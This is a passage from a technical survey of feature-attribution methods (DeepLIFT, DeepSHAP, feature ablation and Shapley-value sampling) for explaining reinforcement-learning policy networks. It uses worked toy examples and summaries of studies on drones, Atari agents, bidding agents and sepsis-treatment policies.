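*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that redundant features can get unequal DeepLIFT scores, because the multipliers depend on the learned weights and on the paths through the network. Unequal scores are sometimes correct. If a drone has two identical altimeters and its network gives one nine times the weight of the other, a 9-to-1 split describes the network accurately. However, a split is inaccurate if it depends on how someone arranged the layers.

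Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most of their tests, especially on simple models. Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which the two methods coincide, including no skip connections, attention or concatenation, but only in the limit of small differences from the baseline. Networks A and B meet the conditions on layers but still get different scores, because the input (3, 1) is far from the baseline (0, 0).

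### DeepSHAP and its bias

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each of many baselines and averages the attributions. It aims to approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which features can be added. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) justifies averaging over baselines by showing that the Shapley values for a set of baselines are the average of the Shapley values for each baseline.

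Averaging the baselines first and running DeepLIFT once would take less compute, but according to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), this is incorrect for nonlinear models. For the bird, with baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1), DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP both give attributions of (0.83, 0.17, 0.5) for the flap logit at (1, 1, 1). The single average baseline, (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.5). The attributions differ because the ReLU responds differently to the average than to the two real game moments.

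Even with one baseline, DeepLIFT scores are not exact Shapley values. For the bird at (1, 1, 1), compared with (0, 0, 0), neither distance nor speed can activate the ReLU alone. Whichever feature is added second gets credit for the whole change, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. DeepLIFT gives 2/3 and 1/3 because it divides the change in proportion to what each feature adds to the ReLU's input. RevealCancel also gives 2/3 and 1/3, since both features change that input in the same direction.

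Deeper networks add a second source of error. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, point out that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values, so combining good approximations from each layer may not give a good overall approximation. They measured the error on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Computing exact Shapley values took 262,144 runs of the network for each of 100 test cases. Their method, which propagates probability distributions through the network, came closer to the exact values than DeepLIFT but needs many more runs than DeepLIFT.

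*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators of Shapley values. Averaging over more baselines makes DeepSHAP's result depend less on which baselines the analyst drew, but it does not remove the bias. The advantage of these methods is speed, because their running time depends on the size of the network and the number of baselines, not on the number of possible feature combinations.

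### Layers that policy networks add

DeepLIFT is complete only if every operation between the observation and the target output has a suitable rule. Policy networks contain several operations that the digit and DNA classifiers lacked.

| Component | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Tanh on a motor command, or clipping to an allowed range | Rescale |
| Dueling head that adds the state value to an action's advantage and subtracts the average advantage | Linear |
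| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | Linear |
| Skip connection or concatenation | Linear |
| Max pooling, or a dueling head that subtracts the largest advantage | Left open by the 2017 paper |
| Layer normalisation, which divides by a spread computed from the current activations | Neither Linear nor Rescale |
| Recurrent gate or attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the observation | Neither Linear nor Rescale |
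| Argmax, which picks the best option | None; its gradient is zero |

DeepLIFT helps most with tanh. When one feature raises the input of tanh from 0 to 3, the multiplier is 0.33 and the feature's score is about 1, although the gradient at 3 is almost zero. But when the output is saturated, features share a nearly fixed total. If a second feature adds another 3 to the input, the output is still about 1 and each feature scores about 0.5, so the first feature's score halves even though it still adds 3. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same effect for sigmoid outputs and prefer to explain the input to the final nonlinearity.

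Gates are a more serious problem. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common design for agents that need to remember earlier observations, use gates to control what they keep by multiplying stored values by numbers between 0 and 1. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can lose completeness when values are multiplied, using the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the output changes by 2. If the program uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues also found that, on networks with LSTM gates, DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to produce meaningful results.

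Software may keep running when it meets such an operation. Ancona and colleagues implement the Rescale rule by replacing the gradient of each known nonlinearity and then running ordinary backpropagation, so any operation without a replacement keeps its plain gradient. The resulting attributions can look normal. The simplest way to detect the problem is to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in the target output, and this check is essential for a recurrent or attention-based policy.

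### Explaining drones

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) is an early demonstration of DeepSHAP on a policy with continuous actions. The policy network received a depth image and six numbers, such as the simulated quadrotor's speed and the angle to its goal. It commanded a forward speed, a vertical speed and a turning rate, and the paper explains each command separately. The baseline was an obstacle-free depth image and the state of a drone that had just taken off, 70 metres from its goal.

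Over 20 flights and 2,858 time steps, features from the depth image contributed most to the forward and vertical speeds, while the angle to the goal contributed most to turning. At one moment, the explanation attributed a right turn to the edge of a boulder, which makes sense. But He and colleagues did not test the scores against the network's behaviour, and they acknowledge that some explanations made no sense.

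Their baseline also affects the wording of the explanations. At the baseline, the network commands 3.71 metres per second. The system describes any clearly lower command as "slow down", so it could use this description for a drone accelerating from rest to 2 metres per second.

*Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (Meer, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) applied DeepSHAP to a deep Q-network that decides which mobile-phone mast a drone connects to. The network reads the drone's position, the amount of data waiting to be sent, the current mast, and the strength and quality of the signals from candidate masts. The network made a median of 12 switches between masts, compared with 75 for a conventional scheme and 32 for a model-based one.

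Meer and colleagues computed attributions for simulated data and for measurements from about 90 real flights. The amount of waiting data ranked first and position second in both sets, but the ranking of the signal measurements changed. This change could mean that the simulator models some features poorly, but it isn't conclusive. The baselines came from the simulator, so the scores for real flights partly reflect how real observations differ from simulated ones. The overall ranking was a poor guide to individual decisions. In one simulated example, position had by far the largest influence and lowered the output, although high position values usually raised it.

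### Checking bidding agents against a simulator

Unlike the two drone studies, Chrysopoulos had a correct answer to compare attributions with, because the AuctionGym simulator for online advertising uses known coefficients to determine how likely a user is to respond to an advertisement. Three agents competed in simulated auctions. Each chose the advertisement with the highest expected value and then used a policy network to decide how much to bid. The agents could not see a fifth of the features that affected the response.

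For the first step, Chrysopoulos averaged the absolute DeepLIFT scores over many auctions and compared the resulting feature ranking with the ranking by the simulator's coefficients. DeepLIFT was good at finding the most important features, even from small samples. It was worse at ranking all the features, and the ranking became less accurate as the number of features grew from 5 to 50. The agents may have caused some of this error, since a network that has learned the wrong coefficients should get attributions that differ from the simulator's coefficients.

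Explaining the whole agent was harder because it chooses the advertisement using argmax, which blocks the gradient. Chrysopoulos tried two substitutes for argmax. The first was the maximum expected value, which ignores part of the information about the chosen advertisement. The second used softmax for the backward pass. To test the scores, Chrysopoulos changed one feature at a time and recorded the effect on the bid. Softmax brought the sum of the scores closer to the correct value, reducing the completeness error from as much as 0.1 to around 0.01, but its scores matched the effects of changing features less well.

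The thesis also compared running times on ordinary processors:

| Method | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 8.4 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| DeepSHAP, 10 baselines | 10.5 seconds | 7.2 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 59 seconds | about 65 minutes |

The time integrated gradients took grew much faster than the number of observations, and some timings varied between runs, so the implementation or the hardware probably accounts for part of the gap. On average, DeepLIFT's attributions also matched the effects of changing features better than those of the other two methods. Chrysopoulos suggests this is because the networks were shallow, which suits DeepLIFT's approximations.

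### DeepLIFT as a training signal

Keeping computation low matters even more if a program computes attributions during training. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DeepLIFT to help a small robot car drive in the real world after training only in simulation. They chose it because it needs less computation than integrated gradients, gives finer maps than Grad-CAM and handles saturation.

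The method uses two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher has already learned to drive in a simulator with randomly varied visuals, and its weights stay fixed. DeepLIFT scores each pixel's contribution to the teacher's left and right wheel commands. The program adds up the absolute scores over both wheels and all colour channels, and scales the result to a map A between 0 and 1. It then creates an altered image I_F by changing the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, which affects lighting and texture but largely preserves shapes. The student sees a blend:

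I_new = I + (1 − A) × (I_F − I)

Pixels that matter to the teacher stay nearly the same, and the rest change. The training objective also penalises the student if its actions or DeepLIFT map differ too much from the teacher's. The pixel changes begin after 50,000 of the 500,000 training steps, once the student can drive reasonably well.

Yao and colleagues tested the policies on two physical tracks, with ten runs per track and task. The average distances before the car finished a lap, left its lane or hit something were:

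| Task | Standard training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 1.07 | 3.49 | 9.95 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 1.20 | 2.81 | 9.86 |

The student drove about three times as far as its teacher, although it stayed further from the centre of the lane in three of the four comparisons. It is unclear whether DeepLIFT caused these large improvements, because the frequency alterations and the teacher's actions also guided the student, and Yao and colleagues did not train a version with a random map, a plain gradient map or no map.

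They also report that the student's attribution maps focus more on lane markings and obstacles than those of the other policies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training objective penalised the student for attributions outside the areas that mattered to the teacher.

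## Feature ablation: replacing one input at a time

Unlike DeepLIFT, feature ablation needs no rules for the layers inside a network, because it only compares the target output with and without each feature. When the feature is a patch of an image, researchers usually call the method occlusion.

### The procedure and its cost

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, define the attribution of feature i as

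aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

where x′ is the baseline, as before. A program computes the scores in a loop:

1. Run the network on x and record the target output.
2. Copy x and set one feature to its baseline value.
3. Run the network on the copy and subtract the new output from the original one.
4. Discard the copy and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next feature.

Feature ablation takes one forward pass for the original observation and one more for each feature or group of features. For the bird, that is four passes. A stack of four Atari frames needs 28,225 passes if every pixel is a feature, and a 2,000-frame episode needs about 56 million. Dividing the image into 7-by-7-pixel squares, each covering all four frames, reduces the number of passes per stack to 145. Every pass returns all of the network's outputs, so scoring ten actions takes no more passes than scoring one, whereas gradient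 methods need a backward pass for each action.

Ablation uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works with argmax and LSTM gates, and rearranging the layers without changing the outputs can't change the scores. The two equivalent networks that received different DeepLIFT scores at (3, 1) both get ablation scores of (1, −1).

### Joint need and redundancy

For the bird's flap logit at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, the three replacements give:

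| Feature replaced | New observation | Flap logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Score | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The attributions add up to 3, but the logit is only 2 higher than at the baseline. The ReLU contributes 1 to the logit only when both distance and speed are present. Replacing either feature removes the whole contribution, so ablation counts it twice.

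The opposite error occurs when features are redundant. Suppose a robot's braking command is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two obstacle sensors, and both are 1. Replacing either reading with 0 leaves the command at 1, so ablation gives both sensors a score of zero, even though together they determine the command.

For two features, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let F₁₁ be the output with both features at their actual values, F₀₀ the output with both at baseline, and F₁₀ and F₀₁ the outputs with only the first or only the second at its actual value. Then

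a₁ + a₂ = (F₁₁ − F₀₀) + I, where I = F₁₁ − F₁₀ − F₀₁ + F₀₀

The interaction I is the part of the change that the two features produce only in combination. It is 1 for the bird's distance and speed, and −1 for the two sensors. Ablation scores are complete only when such interactions are zero or cancel out.

An ablation score therefore measures only how much the output would change if one feature alone were missing. A score of zero does not show that the network ignores the feature. This mistake is easy to make when motor commands are saturated. In the earlier tanh example, where two features each add 3 to the input and DeepLIFT gives each about 0.5, removing either one lowers the command by only about 0.005.

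One remedy is to replace several features together, as Miglani and colleagues suggest for highly correlated features. Replacing the bird's distance and speed as a group lowers the logit by 1, and the score accounts for the other 1, so the attributions now add up to 2. Replacing both obstacle sensors lowers the braking command by 1. However, the analyst has to know which features belong together. A policy with 47 features has 1,081 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss the effect if a third sensor served as a backup. Shapley values deal with both problems, and would give each obstacle sensor an attribution of ½.

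### Choosing a replacement

The baseline value does not have to be a fixed number. Common choices are:

| Replacement | Main drawback for a policy |
|---|---|
| Zero | May carry information, such as "not moving" |
| Average over recorded observations | May be a value that never occurs |
| Values drawn from recorded observations, with the scores averaged | Needs more passes and may contradict the other features |
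| Blurred copy of an image patch | Hardly changes a large area of uniform colour |
| Values drawn to fit the other features | Needs a second model and can hide a feature that the others predict |

The choice of replacement can change the ranking even for a network as small as the bird's. With zero as the replacement, the three features tied. Suppose instead that the replacements come from two recorded observations, (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1), each used half the time. Distance still gets 1, because both replacement values switch the ReLU off. Speed now gets ½, because one of the two recorded speeds equals the current one and changes nothing. The score feature also gets ½.

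Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested these choices on a network that maps floods in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background. The network is not a policy, but the experiment isolates the effect of the replacement. They covered small squares of each image in five ways and measured how much the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere in the flooded area.

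Replacing squares with the darkest value in the image's channel made the background look more important than the water in every type of scene. Water is dark in radar images, so this replacement created false patches of water on land instead of removing information. Using the average background value gave water negative scores in several types of scene, meaning that covering it made the network more confident about the remaining water. Shuffling the pixels within each square mainly highlighted shorelines.

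Schlegel and Hänsch then deleted regions in order of importance to see whether the predictions got worse. For the maps based on the darkest value, the overlap between the predicted and true flood stayed near 0.8 at first. In most types of scene, it fell sharply only after they had deleted 60–95% of the regions, so these maps had ranked the wrong regions first. No replacement gave the most faithful maps in every scene. The deletion test has the same weakness as ablation, because it also has to replace the deleted regions with something. When Schlegel and Hänsch used random noise, the network labelled the noisy regions as water.

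Larger square patches produced larger scores but mixed the effects of everything they covered. Smaller patches gave more detail but required much more computation, because covering a 512-by-512-pixel image without overlaps takes 4,096 patches of 8 pixels a side, compared with 16 patches of 128 pixels a side.

Analysts of Atari policies face similar choices, since a black square may look like empty space, a wall or an enemy, depending on the game. A map is more trustworthy if its main features persist under several replacements, although all of the replacements could share a flaw.

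### Impossible observations

Replacing one feature and keeping the rest can create an observation that could never occur. Suppose a policy reads an object's last two positions, 0.5 and 0.6, and its speed, 0.1 per step. Setting the speed to zero contradicts the positions. Setting the latest position to zero is worse, because the object now seems to have moved 0.5 in the opposite direction. The network may react strongly to this apparent jump, and the analyst would read the reaction as evidence that the latest position is important.

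Stacked frames have the same problem. If an analyst erases the ball from only the latest of four frames, the ball moves across three frames and then vanishes. Erasing it from all four avoids this inconsistency but removes both the ball's position and its motion, so the score can't show which of them mattered.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* classes most edits of this kind as distortions, which change the pixels without changing the state of the game, and warns that the network's output may not be well defined on the resulting images. Statisticians have similarly criticized permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted shuffling flawed because it forces a model to extrapolate, and they propose replacements that preserve the relationships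 between features.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) also argues for drawing replacements from the values that are plausible given the other features, and approximates this by training an additional model. This prevents most contradictions, but a feature's score then depends on whether the other features already supply its information. Suppose a drone has two identical altimeters and its network reads only the first. Given the second altimeter, the only plausible value for the first is its actual reading, so the replacement changes nothing and the first altimeter scores zero. The score correctly reflects that the first altimeter adds no information to the second, but it is dangerously misleading about the controller, which would fail if the first altimeter broke.

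Engineers sometimes want to test how a policy responds to an unrealistic observation. For example, if an altimeter reports zero when it breaks, replacing its reading with zero simulates that fault.

### Blurring Atari frames

Greydanus and colleagues popularised ablation for game-playing agents. They blurred a small round area of the image rather than covering it with a grey square, which would add edges and colours that were not in the image. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without inserting a new object. Their agents received one 80-by-80-pixel frame at a time and used an LSTM to remember earlier ones. They blurred only the current frame and computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies instead of 6,400.

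The score for each location was half the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. Squaring removes the sign, and summing over the logits mixes the chosen action with the others. For the bird at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement, distance and speed would each score ½ because they change only the flap logit. The game score would get 1 because it changes both logits, although it never affects the action. A later method, SARFA, is designed to filter out changes that are not specific to the chosen action.

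Greydanus and colleagues checked the maps against a known answer by adding pixels that encoded an expert agent's chosen action to the game frames. Agents trained to copy the expert could use these hints instead of the game, and their maps clearly differed from those of agents given random hint pixels. The maps also helped students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. Of the 31 students, 48% thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy before they saw the maps, and 26% thought so afterward. This was an easy case because the hints were in a known place and had nothing to do with the game.

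Greydanus and colleagues' analysis of an ordinary Pong agent is harder to judge. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and they concluded that the agent hardly needed to watch the ball because the game is so predictable. Redundancy could produce the same map, because the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball. An agent could estimate the ball's height from either one, so blurring only one might have little effect. The LSTM may also have retained the ball's position from the previous frame. Blurring the ball and the opponent's paddle together over several frames would help distinguish these explanations.

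Of the 46 claims that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* counted, only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. The study ran such experiments on an agent playing Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent earned less reward when the program reset the displayed score every few steps or replaced it with random numbers, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Across the experiments, the score's saliency correlated only weakly with the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but their intensity did not indicate how much the agent's performance depended on it.

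*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five perturbation-based methods on four games. Huber and colleagues point out that scores for Q-networks are also ambiguous, because the networks' outputs reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is. A patch may score highly because it shows that the agent is about to lose, whatever it does.

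### One decision, a whole episode or a new policy

The Amidar experiment changed the score throughout the game, while the saliency maps changed it for one decision at a time. People use the word "ablation" for both procedures, and also for training a new policy without the feature. The bird's speed shows how much the answers can differ:

| Procedure | Question | Answer for the bird's speed |
|---|---|---|
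| Replace it for one decision | Does this output depend on it? | At (1, 1, 1), the flap logit falls by 1 |
| Withhold it for a whole episode | Does this policy need it to perform well? | Yes: with v = 0, the bird never flaps |
| Retrain without it | Does the task require it? | Perhaps not: a new policy could flap whenever the bird is far below the gap |

Replacing a feature for one decision can show that the feature changed the action, but not that the change affected the outcome. In Flappy Bird, for example, a bird that flaps one frame late may still get through the gap. Some methods therefore track what happens after the action. *BXRL* (2026) describes one that either withholds features in a single state and estimates the return from there, or withholds them in every state.

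Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied feature ablation to a policy that uses 47 features to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated sepsis patients. Gross set all the weights leaving one input to zero, which is equivalent to giving the network a zero for that feature at every step, and recalculated the exact probability of survival in the simulation. The intact policy achieves 87.5%, the best possible, and the worst possible policy achieves 63.3%, so removing a feature could lower survival by at most about 24 percentage points.

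Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours caused the largest drop. Shuffling also ranked this feature first, in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness that its perfect survival score would hide. The agreement between the two tests is good evidence that the policy relies on the last dose, but it does not show that a good policy has to. Both tests can also create contradictory patient records. Zero is an ambiguous replacement because, unless the program rescales the inputs, it means that the patient has just received no fluids, not that the dose is unknown.

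Withholding a feature for a whole episode also takes the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where one bad action leads to another. A low return may therefore reflect both the lost information and the unfamiliar observations. Retraining without the feature avoids this, but the result describes a different network, and each feature requires a full training run, or several, since results vary between runs. The new policy may also compensate for the missing feature by relying on others. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an exact result for linear regression, where refitting shifts the removed feature's weight onto the other features to the extent that they predict the removed one.

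In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that importance maps of trained Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible strategy would use. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible for whole games, the agents played no better than random. They had apparently learned to follow the opponent's paddle, whose height has a 99.6% correlation with the ball's.

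Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that performance also drops when the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Each frame then looks ordinary, and only the link between the paddle and the ball is broken. The unfamiliar sight of a game without an opponent might have caused the earlier collapse on its own, but it can't explain this drop.

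Finally, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents without any information about the opponent, and these could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle. The task can therefore be learned without the opponent's position, even though the original agents needed it. The retrained agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, so the comparison does not show how well a pixel-based network would learn without the opponent.

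## Shapley-value sampling: averaging over orders of adding features

Feature ablation removes one feature at a time and keeps the others, so it counts joint effects twice and misses redundant features. The Shapley value corrects both errors by averaging a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

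Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and winning a vote takes a simple majority. No party can win alone, but any two can together, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3. The small party has as much power as the large ones because extra seats count only if they change which groups of parties can win.

### The formula and its axioms

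For a policy, the features are the players and the target output is the payoff. Let g(S) be the target output when the features in the set S are present and the rest are absent. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i brings when features join one by one in a random order.

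With two features, a feature's Shapley value equals its ablation score minus half the interaction between them. Each feature therefore gets ½, both for the bird's distance and speed (1 − ½) and for the two obstacle sensors (0 + ½).

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores satisfy completeness.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if adding either one to any set has the same effect.
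- Nullity: a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the output.
- Linearity: if the target output is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Beechey and colleagues note that nullity follows from the other three axioms. The axioms concern g rather than the network, so their guarantees depend on how the analyst defines an absent feature. Under one common definition, a feature the network never uses can still change g and get a non-zero score.

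### The bird's six orders

For the bird's flap logit at (1, 1, 1), let an absent feature take its value from the baseline (0, 0, 0). Three features can join in six orders, with these changes in the logit:

| Order | Distance | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, v, s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d, s, v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v, d, s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v, s, d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s, d, v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s, v, d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
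| Average | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Distance and speed tie because whichever is added second gets the ReLU's whole contribution. Distance has the larger weight, which puts it ahead under DeepLIFT, but that makes no difference here because each feature is either fully present or fully absent. The extra seats made no difference in parliament for the same reason.

Ancona and colleagues point out that integrated gradients computes Aumann–Shapley values, which apply to games with infinitely many tiny players. In effect, the method cuts each feature into thin slices and adds the slices in random order. Distance and speed then rise together, and each slice of distance adds twice as much to the ReLU's input as a slice of speed.

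The tie is better for someone who wants to know what the flap required, since the bird would not have flapped if either feature had been missing. DeepLIFT's ranking is more useful for deciding which sensor needs to be more precise. At (1, 1, 1), a drop of 0.25 in distance is enough to stop the flap, but speed would have to drop by 0.5.

The tie also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5, 0), distance alone can activate the ReLU, and the Shapley values become 3/4 and 1/4. DeepLIFT still gives 2/3 and 1/3.

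### Sampling the orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of its n features. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. Explaining one decision of the sepsis policy, which has 47 features, would take about 141 trillion runs of the network.

Shapley-value sampling uses a random selection of orders instead. As Miglani and colleagues describe it for Captum, a program works as follows:

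1. Set every feature to its baseline value and record the target output.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time in that order, leaving each one switched on. After each switch, run the network and credit the change in output to the feature just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders and average each feature's changes.

The estimates are unbiased, so they are correct on average over repeated sampling. Each order of n features needs n + 1 outputs, because the output after one switch is also the starting point for the next (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*). With a fixed baseline, all orders share their first and last outputs, so m orders need m(n − 1) + 2 outputs in total. For the sepsis policy, 1,000 orders would take 46,002 runs of the network, compared with 48 for feature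 ablation. As with ablation, one run scores all the actions, and the method works whatever layers the network has.

The changes within a single order always add up to the total change in output, so checking the sum can't show that a program has sampled too few orders.

### How the error shrinks

The typical error of a score is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of that feature's changes across orders and m is the number of orders sampled. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders. For the bird's distance, half of the changes are 0 and half are 1, so σ is 0.5. The typical error is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000. With 100 orders, a gap of 0.1 between the scores for distance and speed would not be unusual, even though their exact scores are equal.

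Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give the number of orders that guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where r is the range of the feature's changes, the largest minus the smallest. For the bird's distance, r is 1, and an error below 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738 orders. A normal approximation suggests 385, but Maleki and colleagues object that such approximations are exact only as the number of orders goes to infinity.

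The formula does not include the number of features, so a policy with more features needs more runs per order but not more orders to estimate any one score accurately. For a policy with 47 features, guaranteeing the accuracy of all 47 scores at once, with r = 1 for each, takes 1,508 orders, about twice as many as for one score.

The range matters more. Adding a feature can change a softmax probability by anything from −1 to 1, so r can be as large as 2, which quadruples the number of orders. A logit usually has no known limits, so the analyst has to estimate the error from the spread of the sampled changes, which may miss a rare combination of features with a large effect. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which scores the channels of an image at each grid position, uses at most 10 orders per position when it samples, but warns that a small fixed number will not be enough in every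 case.

A simple improvement is to follow each random order with its reverse. For the bird, d, v, s gives (0, 1, 1) and s, v, d gives (1, 0, 1), and their average is the exact answer. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one such pair is always exact if features interact only in twos. A pair can fail when three features have to be present together. The feature in the middle of the order then gets 0 and the other two get ½ each, but all three should get 1/3. A deep policy network probably has many such interactions, so explaining it still requires many pairs.

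KernelSHAP, another popular sampling method, draws random sets of features instead of orders. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features are present, and the regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The evidence on which approach is more efficient is mixed:

- In a test by Mayer and Wüthrich with 10 features, pairs of orders were more accurate than the same number of pairs of sets. However, a pair of orders takes about ten times as many runs, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for a given number of runs.
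- Chen and colleagues tested tree-based models. Paired KernelSHAP was the most efficient with 10 and 79 features, but with 280 features the best methods were those that spent more samples on the features whose changes varied most.
- On a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found KernelSHAP less accurate than plain sampling of orders.

The last result is the most relevant to policies that read images, although it comes from a single small classifier.

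### Grouping pixels

Ancona and colleagues needed about four hours and 6 million runs to estimate Shapley values for digit images of 784 pixels. For a stack of four Atari frames, 1,000 orders would take about 28 million runs per decision if pixels were added one at a time, or about 143,000 if they were grouped into the 144 squares used earlier for ablation. Captum lets an analyst define such groups with a mask and then adds all the pixels in a group at once.

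Grouping can also change the scores. Suppose an agent fires only if it can see three objects, so each object has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst puts two of them in one group, that group and the remaining object each get 1/2. The pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the network and the image are the same. An object that covers several grid squares may likewise get a different total from one that fits inside a single square. Groups that follow the objects in the game are easier to interpret than a grid, but a person or another program must first find the objects.

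### What "absent" means

The bird example replaced absent features with a fixed baseline. The other two common definitions use replacements already described for ablation. The marginal definition draws absent values at random from recorded observations, and the conditional definition draws only values that are consistent with the features that are present.

The drone in the earlier example has two identical altimeters, but its network uses only the first. Suppose the target output equals the first altimeter's reading, both altimeters now read 30 metres, and their average reading over the recorded flights is 20 metres.

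| Definition | Output with no features present | First altimeter's score | Second altimeter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zero | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Marginal | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Under the conditional definition, either altimeter's reading is enough to predict the output, so each altimeter gets half the credit, even though the network never uses the second one.

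A fixed baseline is the simplest choice, because each set of features needs only one run of the network. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives axioms that only the fixed-baseline version satisfies. But the scores depend heavily on the baseline, as they do for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

Marginal Shapley values average over many baselines, so a program can estimate them by starting each order from a different recorded observation. They always give zero to a feature that the network does not use, which makes them useful for debugging a controller. Like ablation, they can create impossible observations, such as one altimeter reading 30 metres while its twin reads 5. Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to these observations cannot be interpreted, and that the guarantee of zero is less valuable for neural networks, which tend to use every input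 to some degree. The second argument is less convincing, because an engineer would still want to know that a network barely uses one of its altimeters.

The conditional definition avoids impossible observations. It can also reveal that a model relies on information about a protected characteristic, such as sex, through other features that correlate with it. However, a high score no longer shows that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues mention a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still rank the index as important because it correlates with features such as arm circumference.

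Conditional values are also hard to estimate because few recorded observations may match a feature's value exactly, such as a person's height of 5.879 feet. If no two recorded observations share a value for any feature, knowing any single feature identifies the current observation and its output, so all features get equal scores, whatever the network does. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* likewise finds that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data.

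The usual remedy is to train a second model, either to generate plausible values for the absent features or to predict the network's output without them. Chen and colleagues consider these the most promising options, but the true conditional averages are normally unknown, so the second model's accuracy is difficult to check.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning what function a model computes and conditional values for learning what information it depends on. An engineer who wants to know which broken sensor would disable a drone needs the marginal version. The choice is not always obvious from published results. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but Mayer and Wüthrich note that sampling programs typically use the marginal one because it requires less computation.

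### Explaining a tree model instead of the network

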